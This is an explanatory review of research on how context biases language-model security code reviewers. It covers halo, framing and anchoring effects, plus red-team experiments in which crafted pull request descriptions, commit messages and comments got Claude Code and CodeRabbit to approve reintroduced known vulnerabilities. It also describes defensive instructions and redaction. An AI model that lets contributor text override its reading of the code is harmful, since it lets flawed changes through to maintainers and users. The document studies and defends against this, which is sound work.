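Some review tools have rules about comments. According to Evron, OpenAI's Codex Security dismisses a finding only when the source code supports the dismissal, and Capital One's VulnHunter checks its reliance on comments before dismissing anything. A Rust review tool from the security company Trail of Bits leaves more to the model. It treats a developer's safety comment as a possible reason to dismiss a finding if the model decides the stated condition holds. The tool omits dismissed findings from its main report but lists them in other output files, where a person can check them.

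## Author reputation, task wording and earlier verdicts

An author's job title is not a claim about the code, unlike a false comment about a null pointer, which a reviewer with the whole project could check. Shahriar and colleagues tested whether details like job titles still change the verdicts of eight models when the code stays the same.

The researchers looked for three effects that psychologists first described in people. The halo effect occurs when a good impression of someone in one respect improves judgements of them in others. In a classic study, military officers rated good-looking soldiers as more intelligent and more dependable. The framing effect occurs when the description of the options changes which one people choose. Anchoring occurs when an early piece of information pulls a later judgement towards it. In one experiment, people saw a random number before estimating the percentage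 of United Nations countries that are African. Those who saw 65 estimated 45%, and those who saw 10 estimated 25%.

### Six changes of context

The researchers wrote two versions of each effect, and each version had a reassuring and an alarming form.

| Effect | Version | Reassuring context | Alarming context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | Security | The author is a senior security engineer from a famous team | The author is a newly hired graduate |
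| Halo | General | The author has a long record of efficient code | The author is new, with earlier work rejected as inefficient |
| Framing | Consequences | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
| Framing | Task | Check that the code follows security guidelines | Look for violations of security guidelines |
| Anchoring | Explicit | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable |
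| Anchoring | Implicit | The code passed its earlier checks | The code failed its earlier checks |

A neutral prompt, which only asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable, gave a baseline.

The five open models were Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3. The three commercial models were GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

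The researchers took the C and C++ code from the 435 PrimeVul test pairs. They took 970 vulnerable Python samples and 1,242 vulnerable Java samples from *CleanVul* (2024), a dataset built by having a language model pick security fixes out of millions of commits. The Python and Java samples have no fixed versions, so the researchers could measure only changes in recall on them. About 9% of the functions that *CleanVul* labels vulnerable are probably not vulnerable, but this matters little here because the same functions appear in every context.

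### The recall gap

Shahriar and colleagues measure each effect by the recall gap, which is recall in the alarming context minus recall in the reassuring one. Llama 4 flagged 96.55% of the vulnerable C/C++ functions when the author was a new graduate and 83.91% when the author was a senior security engineer, a recall gap of 12.64 percentage points.

A positive gap means the model flagged more in the alarming context, which is the expected result. The next table gives the gaps for C/C++ in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

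| Model | Halo, security | Halo, general | Framing, consequences | Framing, task | Anchoring, explicit | Anchoring, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 12.6 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 40.9 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 21.6 | 11.2 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 26.0 | −9.4 | 21.6 |
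| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | 1.1* | 21.5 | 11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7* | −0.4* | 13.6 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 0.0* | 19.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

To compare models, the researchers divided the size of each gap by the model's recall with the neutral prompt. Averaged over all the models and languages, this relative susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for halo. The measure exaggerates the effect on models that find few flaws with the neutral prompt. DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 have similar gaps in the first column, but DeepSeek's relative figure is 52% and Llama 3.3's is 34%, because DeepSeek's neutral recall was only a third. The three effects rank in the same order when measured in percentage points, with average C/C++ gaps of about 22 for framing, 16 for anchoring and 14 for halo.

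Chance can't explain most of the gaps. Of the 144 gaps across the three languages, 133 are statistically significant, compared with about seven expected if the context made no difference. The researchers also repeated the C/C++ tests three times on a smaller set of functions with every model except Gemini, and 37 of 42 gaps were clearly different from zero. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested how cues, including authority, affect models that judge code. It also found that verdicts were highly sensitive to the prompt when the code stayed the same.

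The statement that recognising safe code prevents delays lowered recall the most, by an average of 25 points from the neutral baseline, while the warning about a breach left recall almost unchanged. Llama 3.3 flagged 227 of the 435 vulnerable functions with the neutral prompt and 46 after the statement about delays. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security reviews with the danger of a breach, so the warning adds nothing, while the statement about delays adds a new consideration in favour of labelling code safe.

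Asking the model to find violations raised recall by 16 points on average, and asking it to confirm compliance lowered recall by less than 4.

### Models that moved the other way

Framing moved every model in the expected direction. Halo and anchoring did not.

GPT 5.2 flagged fewer vulnerable functions when the prompt said an earlier analysis had marked them vulnerable. Its recall fell by 9 points from the baseline, while an earlier verdict of "safe" made almost no difference. The same effect appeared in Java and Python. Mistral's answers also shifted away from the earlier verdict, but only when the verdict was explicit. When the context implied the verdict by mentioning failed checks, its answers shifted strongly toward it.

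The reversed halo effects are smaller and less certain. With the senior engineer as author, GPT 5.2 caught 23 vulnerabilities that it missed with the new graduate, and missed only 5 that it caught with the graduate. But the effect was not significant in the repeated runs, and it changed direction when the researchers removed randomness from the model's choice of words. There is better evidence of a reversal for Claude in Java, where it flagged 71% of the vulnerable functions attributed to the senior engineer and 61% of those attributed to the graduate.

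In C/C++, Claude's halo gap is close to zero. Shahriar and colleagues argue that two opposing effects nearly cancel out, because Claude's verdict changed in the expected direction on 12 functions and in the other direction on 15. But ordinary variation between runs would also produce a nearly even split, and the study doesn't report how many verdicts change when Claude reads the same prompt twice.

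Claude's C/C++ recall was 73% with the neutral prompt and about 83% with either of the two authors in the security version. Mentioning an author, whoever it was, seems to have made Claude flag more code. The small recall gap doesn't show this because it compares the two authors only with each other.

The open models were about six times as susceptible to the halo effect as the commercial ones. In four of the five, the senior engineer's name accounted for most of the effect in the security version. It lowered recall by 7 to 17 points from the baseline, while the graduate's name raised it by no more than 7. Moon and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their contest programs, where only the comment crediting a beginner had a clear effect.

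Studies of academic peer review disagree in a similar way. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that language models gave higher ratings to papers from prestigious institutions and senior researchers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models and found that the author's prestige changed neither their scores nor how many errors they detected. Because the results conflict and the cause is unknown, the effect of an author's prestige has to be measured for each model and task.

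### More flags without better judgement

To test whether an alarming context helps a model find more vulnerabilities without raising more false alarms, Shahriar and colleagues compared each recall gap in C/C++ with the matching gap in the false positive rate. When the author changed from the senior engineer to the graduate, Llama 4's recall rose by 12.64 points and its false positive rate rose by 12.63.

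Nearly all the results follow this pattern. A straight line fitted to the 48 pairs of gaps has a slope of 0.994, so a 10-point rise in recall comes with a rise of about 9.9 points in the false positive rate. The correlation is 0.965, where 1 would put every point exactly on a line. The researchers compare the context to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less willing to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones.

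Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, calls these two things sensitivity and the criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes sensitivity as the difference between an observer's evidence when a signal is present and when it is absent. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. The context mostly changed the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones.

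This also explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, barely changed. The C/C++ test has equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, so

precision = recall / (recall + false positive rate).

If the two rates are equal, precision is one half, however high or low they are. Llama 4's precision is 96.55 / (96.55 + 96.08) = 0.50 with the graduate and 83.91 / (83.91 + 83.45) = 0.50 with the senior engineer.

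| Model and context | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, senior engineer | 83.9% | 83.5% | 50.1% |
| Llama 4, new graduate | 96.6% | 96.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.3, neutral | 52.2% | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.3, statement about delays | 10.6% | 6.9% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, neutral | 73.1% | 63.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, senior engineer | 83.2% | 79.5% | 51.1% |
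| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning about a breach | 67.1% | 67.3% | 49.9% |

Llama 3.3 is an exception after the statement about delays, but its precision of 60.5% comes from only 46 correct flags and 30 false ones. Even a precision of 50% makes the models look better than they are, because half the functions in the test are vulnerable. The full PrimeVul dataset that Ding and colleagues built has about 33 benign functions for every vulnerable one. At that ratio, with the same recall and false positive rate, only about 3% of Llama 4's flags would be correct.

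The slope of 0.994 is less surprising given that most of the models could hardly tell the vulnerable and fixed versions apart to begin with. With the neutral prompt, Llama 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the fixed ones. If context changes how often such a model flags code, both rates will rise or fall together. The result shows that no context made the models much better at telling the versions apart, but it is little evidence of how the same cues would affect a reviewer that could already do so.

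Claude and Gemini are the best guide here because they were the best at telling vulnerable code from safe code with the neutral prompt. Claude's recall was then 9.7 points above its false positive rate. This gap shrank to 3.7 points when the prompt named a senior engineer as the author, and disappeared when it warned about a breach. The study doesn't test whether these particular drops are significant. But the gap didn't widen in any of the 18 combinations of commercial model and context version, so the added context may have made these models worse at recognizing vulnerable code, as well as changing how readily they flagged it. The gap did widen for some open models, by at most 3.6 points.

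### Flags with an invented flaw

Recall in this study counts any flag on a vulnerable function, even if the model names the wrong flaw. Liu and Böhme's test of CREED did not count flags that named the wrong flaw.

GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe with the neutral prompt and when the author was described as a new graduate, but flagged them when the author was described as a senior engineer. When the researchers read its explanations, they found that it had identified the real flaw in two cases, was partly right in two more, and was clearly wrong in the other five. Counting only the verdicts would treat all nine as extra detections.

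One of the five functions assumes that every attribute in a saved machine-learning model has a different name, so a file with duplicate names crashes the program. With the neutral prompt, GPT classified the function as safe and described its pointers as pointing to stable elements. When the prompt attributed the code to the senior engineer, GPT flagged the function because of a pointer that might outlive its data. No such problem exists, and GPT's earlier description of the pointers was correct. An auditor who followed up the flag would find nothing wrong with the pointers and might close the case without finding the duplicate-name flaw.

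Nine functions and one model are too few to estimate how common this is, although Shahriar and colleagues report seeing it in every model. The answer format may also encourage it. The prompt told the models not to write out their thinking. Because a model writes its answer in order, the explanation, limited to ten words, came too late to help it reach the verdict. The model also gave each verdict in a single reply, with no chance to recheck the code.

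A reviewer that works through the code in writing before deciding might be harder to sway, but the study can't show whether this is true. In *ALIBI*, long reasoning didn't protect most of the detectors from false comments.

### Why some flaws shift more than others

Some flaws are visible in a line or two, such as a copy into a fixed-size buffer with no length check. Others appear only when the reader follows a value or an object's lifetime through the function. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common types of weakness in PrimeVul into these two groups, which they called pattern-matchable and reasoning-dependent, and disagreed about only one type.

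Author reputation changed recall by an average of 16.97 points for reasoning-dependent flaws and 8.58 points for pattern-matchable ones. Anchoring and task wording also had a larger effect on reasoning-dependent flaws.

| Context | Reasoning-dependent | Pattern-matchable |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | 16.97 | 8.58 |
| Anchoring | 16.79 | 10.47 |
| Framing, task | 23.23 | 18.00 |
| Framing, consequences | 25.72 | 24.81 |

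Shahriar and colleagues think that when a flaw has a visible signature, the model bases its verdict on that signature, whoever wrote the code. When the flaw is hidden, the code looks mostly correct and the model is close to undecided, so a small influence can change its verdict. The statement about delays seems to be strong enough to change verdicts in both groups.

This explains the pattern well, but a model may flag code with a visible signature without identifying a flaw. If it flags every function that copies data into a buffer, it will flag both the vulnerable version and the fixed one, whatever author's name is attached. The researchers give recall for each type of weakness but not the false positive rate, so their figures can't show whether the model recognizes the vulnerability or flags all code of that kind.

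The two groups are also less clearly separated than their names suggest. Use after free is classed as reasoning-dependent and shifted by 20 points under halo, while double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, is classed as pattern-matchable and shifted by 5. Yet spotting either one requires knowing when the program released the memory. Some types also have only about ten samples, so one function can change a model's recall for that type by about 10 points.

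The result is still a problem for auditors. Simple tools already catch many flaws with obvious signatures, so the main reason to add a language model is to find flaws that need reasoning, and an irrelevant detail is most likely to change the model's verdicts on those.

### Is an author's record useful information?

People have good reasons to read a beginner's code more carefully, and a failed security check is a reason to expect a problem. A model that changes its verdict because of such facts isn't necessarily biased if it uses them sensibly.

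Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection should find nothing in a function whose flaw has been fixed, so it should not raise the false positive rate, yet that rate rises almost as much as recall. They add that when the author is described in reassuring terms, models call some functions safe that they flag when no author is mentioned, even though the code is just as vulnerable.

These replies work if the author's record is only a reason to look harder. But the record can also be evidence of how likely a flaw is, and then a sensible reviewer would behave much as the models did. Suppose a reviewer believes that 20% of the functions in a batch are vulnerable, then learns that 80% are. The odds of a flaw rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. The reviewer doesn't know which functions are vulnerable, so the increase applies to all of them, and the reviewer should flag more of both the vulnerable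 and the fixed functions. A reviewer who learns little from the code itself should rely on such background facts even more.

*Represented but misread* (2026) measured models not yet trained as assistants against this sixteenfold shift. On a logarithmic scale, they moved only 6 to 51% as far as they should have. Models can therefore underuse a background fact that plainly matters, so a general habit of following the prompt doesn't fully explain a large response to an author's name.

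A similar defence applies to the statement about delays. The two descriptions in the classic framing experiments are logically equivalent, but here one mentions the harm from false alarms and the other the harm from missed flaws. A reviewer can reasonably demand more evidence before flagging code if false alarms do a lot of harm. The researchers acknowledge that their two task descriptions are not equivalent either. The framing results show how easily wording changes a verdict, but not all of them show an error in reasoning.

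The stronger evidence of bias is behaviour that no sensible use of the information would produce. An earlier finding of "vulnerable" made GPT 5.2 flag fewer vulnerable functions, though such a finding should not make a flaw less likely. An author's weak record might justify suggesting a second look at a function, but it doesn't justify reporting a pointer error that isn't there. Liu and Gao also tested false claims about specific checks in the code and found that reassuring claims changed verdicts more than alarming ones did. A simple change in willingness to flag would not explain that difference.

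Even when it is reasonable for a model to consider the author's record, doing so causes a problem in an audit. The audit team usually knows who wrote the code and can decide for itself how much that matters. If the model has already adjusted its verdict for the author's reputation, the team will count that reputation twice while believing that it has an independent reading of the code.

### Telling the model to ignore the context

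In a simulated review tool, Shahriar and colleagues found that forged pull request details could make a model mark as safe up to 97% of the vulnerable functions it had previously flagged. They then tested two prompt instructions as defences. The general one told the model to base its assessment only on the code and not on metadata or comments. The detailed one listed the kinds of text to distrust and warned that the person submitting the code had written all of them.

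The table shows the share of earlier detections that each model lost.

| Model | No defence | General instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |
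| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |

The detailed instruction helped GPT and Gemini a lot. The open models still lost at least 39% of their detections, and Claude lost more with either instruction than without one. The researchers don't explain Claude's result.

Even the good results for GPT and Gemini are hard to interpret, because the study doesn't report false positives for the defences. A warning that the submitter may be hostile also makes the code seem suspect, so it could restore detections by making the model flag nearly everything. Both models already flagged at least 80% of the fixed functions with the neutral prompt. Testing the defences on those fixed functions would show whether the models can still tell them from the vulnerable ones.

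The baseline for these figures also had no pull request details, so some of the losses may come from adding any pull request, honest or forged. An honest pull request with ordinary details would have been a useful control, especially for Claude, whose losses are small enough for this to matter.

A simpler defence is to withhold the details. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper pointed out that it hadn't tested this. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) tried something similar with human reviewers in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. They withheld the author's identity in 5,217 code reviews by 300 professional engineers, but the engineers could often guess it.

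Shahriar and colleagues reply that removing everything can discard useful information, because a description may explain what a change is for and what it assumes. Author and branch names are easy to remove, but forging them had the weakest effect on most models. Forged descriptions and commit messages had stronger effects, and those fields are also the most useful to a reviewer. One compromise they suggest, but haven't tested, is to hide the description and commit message while the model judges whether the code is secure, and show them only when it checks whether the change does what its author intended. *When AI Agrees Too Much* examines the same problem in working review tools.

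## Pull request descriptions in two working review tools

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, read a contributor's description of a change as well as the change itself. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether that description could cause such tools to accept known vulnerabilities in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*. The paper first appeared in March 2026. Its latest version, retitled *When AI Agrees Too Much*, adds CodeRabbit, two more models, and a comparison in which the same changes have neutral descriptions.

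Automated review is already common. Mitropoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 industry report that found AI took part in reviewing 14% of 40.3 million pull requests. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites a newer figure from GitHub, where more than one in five reviews involves an agent. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be used to measure how fast the practice is growing.

### What the tools read

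Claude Code can run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job when something happens in a project. When somebody opens a pull request, the job copies the repository and starts Claude Code with a prompt the maintainers wrote. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) lists the changed lines, title, description and comments among the text Claude Code can read, and warns that some of this text comes from people the maintainers have no reason to trust. Claude Code can also open other files, look through the project's history and search the web.

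Each project decides what happens after the review. xbmc, the project behind the Kodi media player, prompted Claude Code to comment if it found problems and to approve the pull request if it didn't. Anthropic also runs a separate service, which the study did not test. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents examine each change, another step then checks their findings against the code, and the service never approves or blocks the change.

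CodeRabbit reviews every new pull request and later commits as they arrive. CodeRabbit's *Context engineering* (2025) explains that the service copies the repository, maps how its parts depend on each other and runs more than 40 other checking tools. The service also reads the titles and descriptions of past pull requests, along with any linked issue, to find out why somebody made a change. The model gets about as much context as code to review. The company claims this makes reviews more accurate but gives no measurements.

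According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a Claude Code run fails unless the person who triggered it has permission to change the repository or a maintainer has made an exception. The example review job also skips pull requests from forks (outside copies) of a public repository, because GitHub withholds the credentials the job needs. A maintainer can still request a review of these pull requests by mentioning Claude in a comment.

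Mitropoulos and colleagues ran the Claude Code reviews on their own machines, using each project's real review prompt, so they tested the reviewer's judgement but not the controls on who can reach it. Their results therefore apply most directly to projects that have opened automated review to outsiders, and to contributors who already have write access.

### Telling the model that the code has no bugs

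Before testing the tools, the researchers ran an exploratory study of the models without them. They took 497 files from real projects, 247 vulnerable and 250 patched, written in C, PHP and JavaScript. The flaws were of four common types: reading outside a buffer, writing outside a buffer, SQL injection, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code in a visitor's browser. The typical file had 707 lines, and the typical patch changed five of them.

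Six models reviewed each file under five prompt framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. The prompt was neutral, suggested that the code might have a vulnerability, asserted that it had a particular type of vulnerability, suggested that it was secure, or asserted that it was free of particular types of vulnerability. Shahriar and colleagues also varied the wording while holding the code fixed, but none of their framings stated outright what the reviewer was supposed to find out.

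When the prompt stated that there were no such bugs, the share of vulnerable files that GPT-4o-mini flagged fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, it fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%.

Here too, a model could flag a vulnerable file for the wrong flaw, so the researchers compared every such flag from the four models in the March version with the actual fix. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the share of patched files that each model flagged.

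| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Flagged, "no bugs" | Right flaw named, neutral | Right flaw named, "no bugs" | Patched files flagged, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% | 95.2% |

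With the neutral prompt, these models flagged patched files almost as often as vulnerable ones. Even when they correctly flagged a vulnerable file, they named a problem other than the catalogued one 58% to 71% of the time.

DeepSeek V3 flagged 106 fewer vulnerable files after the assertion, but the number of files where it named the right flaw fell by only about nine. Most of the flags it lost had little value because they didn't name the right flaw. GPT-4o-mini's loss was more serious, as its correct findings fell from about 77 to 8.

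The researchers also read 160 false alarms to find their causes. With memory flaws, the models sometimes flagged a risky copying function without accounting for the bounds check that made it safe. With injection flaws, they often treated every variable as if it held text from a user. A flag raised this way rests on little analysis, so an assertion that the code is clean may be enough to reverse it.

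Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that the bias is lopsided, because telling a model that code is clean makes it miss many more vulnerabilities, while telling it that code is faulty adds few false alarms. That comparison can understate the second effect, because some models had high false alarm rates to begin with. GPT-4o-mini already flagged 96.8% of the patched files, so its rate could rise by at most 3.2 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the most room for an increase, and its rate rose from 68.4% to 82.0% when the prompt asserted a specific flaw. Oddly, the weaker suggestion that there might be a flaw lowered the rate to 43.2%.

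The March version also doesn't report how often the models flagged patched files after the assurance that the code was clean. If those flags fell just as steeply, the assurance mostly made the models less willing to flag anything, which is what Shahriar and colleagues found when they changed the context.

### Putting old vulnerabilities back

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects, 17 to test Claude Code and 16 to test CodeRabbit. The Claude Code group included the content management system Strapi, which has about 71,000 stars on GitHub, and several much smaller projects. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote a pull request that undid the fix.

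With neutral descriptions, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. Results on ordinary vulnerability tests are much worse, but these changes undid earlier fixes, which is easier to catch than most flaws. The reviewer sees the removed lines, which often include the check that made the code safe, whereas new code that never had the check gives no such clue. The project's history may also contain the original fix and an explanation of why it was needed.

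The one change Claude Code accepted was in the Python toolkit for MCP, a standard for connecting language models to other software. The flaw affects only a few unusual configurations, which the researchers think is why the tool missed it. They also acknowledge that undoing a fix doesn't necessarily bring the vulnerability back, because another part of the program may now prevent it, in which case approving the change might be correct.

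To check whether the neutral rejections were due to chance, the researchers repeated each of those reviews ten times. Claude Code rejected 14 of its 16 changes every time, and CodeRabbit rejected 11 of 13 every time. Claude Code accepted a change in 7 of 160 repeat reviews, and CodeRabbit did so in 11 of 130. *ALIBI* had no such control for its repeated attempts, so the effect of changing the text is easier to see in this study.

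### Why claims of authority didn't work

Plain appeals to authority had no reliable advantage over neutral text and sometimes made the reviewers more suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise showed a negligible gap between senior and junior authors in C/C++, and Moon and colleagues found a similar result for their expert comment.

In a related test in the March version, the researchers gave GitHub Copilot, another review assistant, 34 pull requests that undid fixes. All of them used the same description, which presented the change as a security improvement and cited well-known security guidance. These were hard cases, because all four models in the exploratory study had missed the flaws when told the code was clean. Many of the fixes had added only a small check, such as one for a null pointer or an exact boundary.

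Copilot still rejected 22 of the 34. It approved six and gave mixed advice on the other six.

In several of the rejections, Copilot compared the description with the code and found that they did not match. One pull request was described as improving protection against SQL injection, but it removed a call to `intval`, which converts input to a whole number and so strips out anything an attacker might have added. Copilot pointed out that this worked against the stated aim. In another rejection, it noted that the change removed `htmlentities`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. In one of the mixed reviews, it noted that the changed line seemed unrelated to the stated purpose.

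Claude Code reacted similarly to some of the other texts in the March version. It rejected a change to xbmc and listed "Misleading security analysis in PR description" among the problems. It also disputed a claim in a pull request for WhoDB, a database browser, that the check being removed had provided no security.

A project's history can also help a reviewer detect a harmful change. In the March version, Claude Code rejected a change to Shakapacker, a tool for building web applications, even after the researchers had revised the description. They think this was probably because the commit message for the original fix began by calling it a critical security fix. An earlier contributor wrote that message, and someone submitting a new change can't easily alter it. But in the latest version, which allowed more revisions, Claude Code eventually accepted all 17 changes.

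Claims of authority probably fail here because they don't show that the change is safe. If a change deletes a bounds check, for example, the author's job title doesn't explain what will now keep the index inside the array. A security label on a change that removes protection is itself a reason to look again.

### Arguments written for the change

When the researchers instead tailored their arguments to each change and revised them repeatedly, the tools accepted 32 of the 33 changes. The tools had already accepted four of the 33 with neutral text, so the arguments reversed the verdict on at least 28 of the other 29.

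The approvals were less stable than that total suggests. When the researchers submitted the accepted changes again with the same text, Claude Code approved them in 76% of the repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. A project that required approval from several separate reviews would have stopped some of these changes. The averages don't show how many, because some changes may pass every time while others pass only occasionally.

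Still, those rates are far above the 4% and 8% at which the tools accepted neutral versions of changes they had first rejected. Chance may explain some of the approvals, but not most of them.

As in *ALIBI*, a reason that addressed the specific concern often changed the verdict, while a general assurance had little effect. In the exploratory study, Claude Opus 4.5 was told only that the code was clean, so its small drop is poor evidence that it would resist a good argument.

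### Removing the contributor's text

A contributor can explain a pull request in three places: the description, the commit message, and comments added to the code. To find out which of these had misled the tools, the researchers removed them one at a time. The table shows how many changes each tool still accepted.

| Text removed | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
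| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| *Neutral text, for comparison* | 1 | 3 |

With all three removed, both tools still accepted only the four changes they had accepted with neutral text, so these misses need another explanation, such as a flaw that is hard to see or no longer dangerous.

Some individual reversals were large. In the March version, Claude Code gave a perfect security score to a Strapi change when it could read the pull request description. When it couldn't, it reported a critical concern that the change removed validation without replacing it.

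Removing only the description was not always enough. In the March version, Claude Code still did not clearly reject five changes. Two were in MLflow, which helps teams manage machine-learning models, and one each was in the chatbot builder Typebot, WhoDB and the MCP toolkit. In WhoDB and one of the MLflow cases, the misleading explanation remained in a code comment, which the tool now praised for explaining the change.

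Claude Code caught four of these five when the researchers also told it to ignore the commit's text. In Typebot, for example, it now identified that the change removed a check on who owned a piece of data. It missed the flaw in the MCP toolkit, which it also accepted with neutral text. Some reviews still referred to the commit's text despite the instruction. The latest version gets the same result by deleting the text, so the result doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

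With only the description removed, the commit message and comments together still misled Claude Code in four cases. Neither misled it when the other was removed too. Two statements that agree may be more convincing than one, or some of those four verdicts might have changed on a second run.

CodeRabbit depended much less on the description, since it still accepted 11 changes without it. It also missed one extra change when only the comments remained and a different one when only the commit message remained. Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that either can be enough to mislead it. They may be right, but CodeRabbit also accepted the change in 8% of the repeated neutral reviews. At that rate, chance alone might produce about one extra approval among 13 changes.

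A simple instruction seems to have helped Copilot. When the researchers told it to disregard the pull request's text and judge only the changed lines, it rejected all 12 changes it had approved or been unsure about. But they gave the instruction only in those 12 cases and had no neutral version for comparison. Some of the 12 might have come out differently on a second try anyway, and moving from mixed advice to rejection is a small change. Open models in the study by Shahriar and colleagues still lost many detections after a detailed warning, so deleting the text looks safer than telling the model to ignore it.

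These tests don't show how well redaction would work against someone who planned for it, because the researchers wrote the misleading text for a reviewer that could read all of it. Removing everything the contributor wrote would leave few ways to get around redaction, but names in the code would remain. The paper suggests replacing those with neutral names too, although the renaming experiments showed that this can make code harder for some models to follow.

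### What the reviewer loses

All 33 changes reintroduced a known flaw, so a tool that rejected every change would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how redaction affects honest pull requests.

A developer might delete a length check because the function's caller now does the same check, and explain this in one sentence of the pull request description. Without that sentence, a reviewer should flag the missing check. A tool that can search the repository may find the new check without the description, which then only saves time, but a tool that sees only the changed lines cannot.

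Other facts aren't in the code. One of the tested changes, to a WordPress plugin called Simple History, reduced how thoroughly the plugin hid passwords in its logs. With the description, Claude Code accepted this as reasonable for a debugging feature that only administrators could use and had to switch on. Without the description, it called the change a critical security problem. The second verdict was right, because this was a catalogued vulnerability. But how much a debugging log may reveal depends partly on who will read it and what the project has promised its users, and the code doesn't always show this.

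People rely on these explanations too. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* advises reviewers to ask for a summary or smaller parts before commenting on a large pull request that has no plan. CodeRabbit needs linked issues to check whether a change does what somebody asked for.

These losses are a reason to prefer the compromise that Shahriar and colleagues suggest, which hides the description only during the security check. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this would produce. A human reviewer could settle many of them by reading the description, but would then have to check its explanation against the code, which the tool failed to do.

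Mitropoulos and colleagues go further and suggest that projects could stop running automated security reviews on pull requests from people they don't trust, because an approval may give false confidence. That seems to discard too many useful warnings. The tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes when the text was neutral, and an honest contributor who undoes a fix by mistake won't write an elaborate defence of it. A project can act on the tool's warnings without treating their absence as evidence that a change is safe. In particular, it shouldn't merge a change automatically when the tool approves it.

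The suggestion also assumes that human reviewers would do better. The researchers believe their pull requests would have looked suspicious to a person, but they didn't test this.

### Precedents among human reviewers

People have let harmful changes through because they trusted an author or an explanation. XZ Utils is a compression package used across much of the Linux world. In an attack discovered in 2024, one of its trusted maintainers hid a backdoor, a secret way into other people's systems, in what looked like routine maintenance. Mitropoulos and colleagues recount that it went unnoticed for months. The access check in Claude Code's GitHub job would not have stopped someone in that position, because a maintainer can already change the repository.

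In the other case they cite, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel as ordinary contributions, and some got past the kernel's reviewers.

Neither case closely matches the experiments. The attack on XZ Utils relied on trust that its author had built over a long time, whereas the pull requests in the study had to succeed on their text alone. The Minnesota patches are more similar, since each came with a harmless-sounding reason for a harmful change. That case also shows that human review doesn't reliably catch such changes, although it gives no rate to compare with 32 out of 33.

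Both cases involved deceiving people, not language models. Mitropoulos and colleagues document no real attack that succeeded by biasing an AI reviewer, and they ran their own experiments in isolated copies of the projects. Such an attack might be hard to recognise afterwards, because a merged change that undid an old fix, with a plausible explanation and an approving review, would look much like an honest mistake.

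## Assurances from static analysis tools

Static analysers make mistakes, and an LLM reviewer that relies on an analyser's wrong guarantee can miss a flaw just as easily as if it had relied on a false comment. Analyser output looks much safer to show a reviewer than a contributor's description of a pull request, because only the contributor might have a reason to make the change sound safe.

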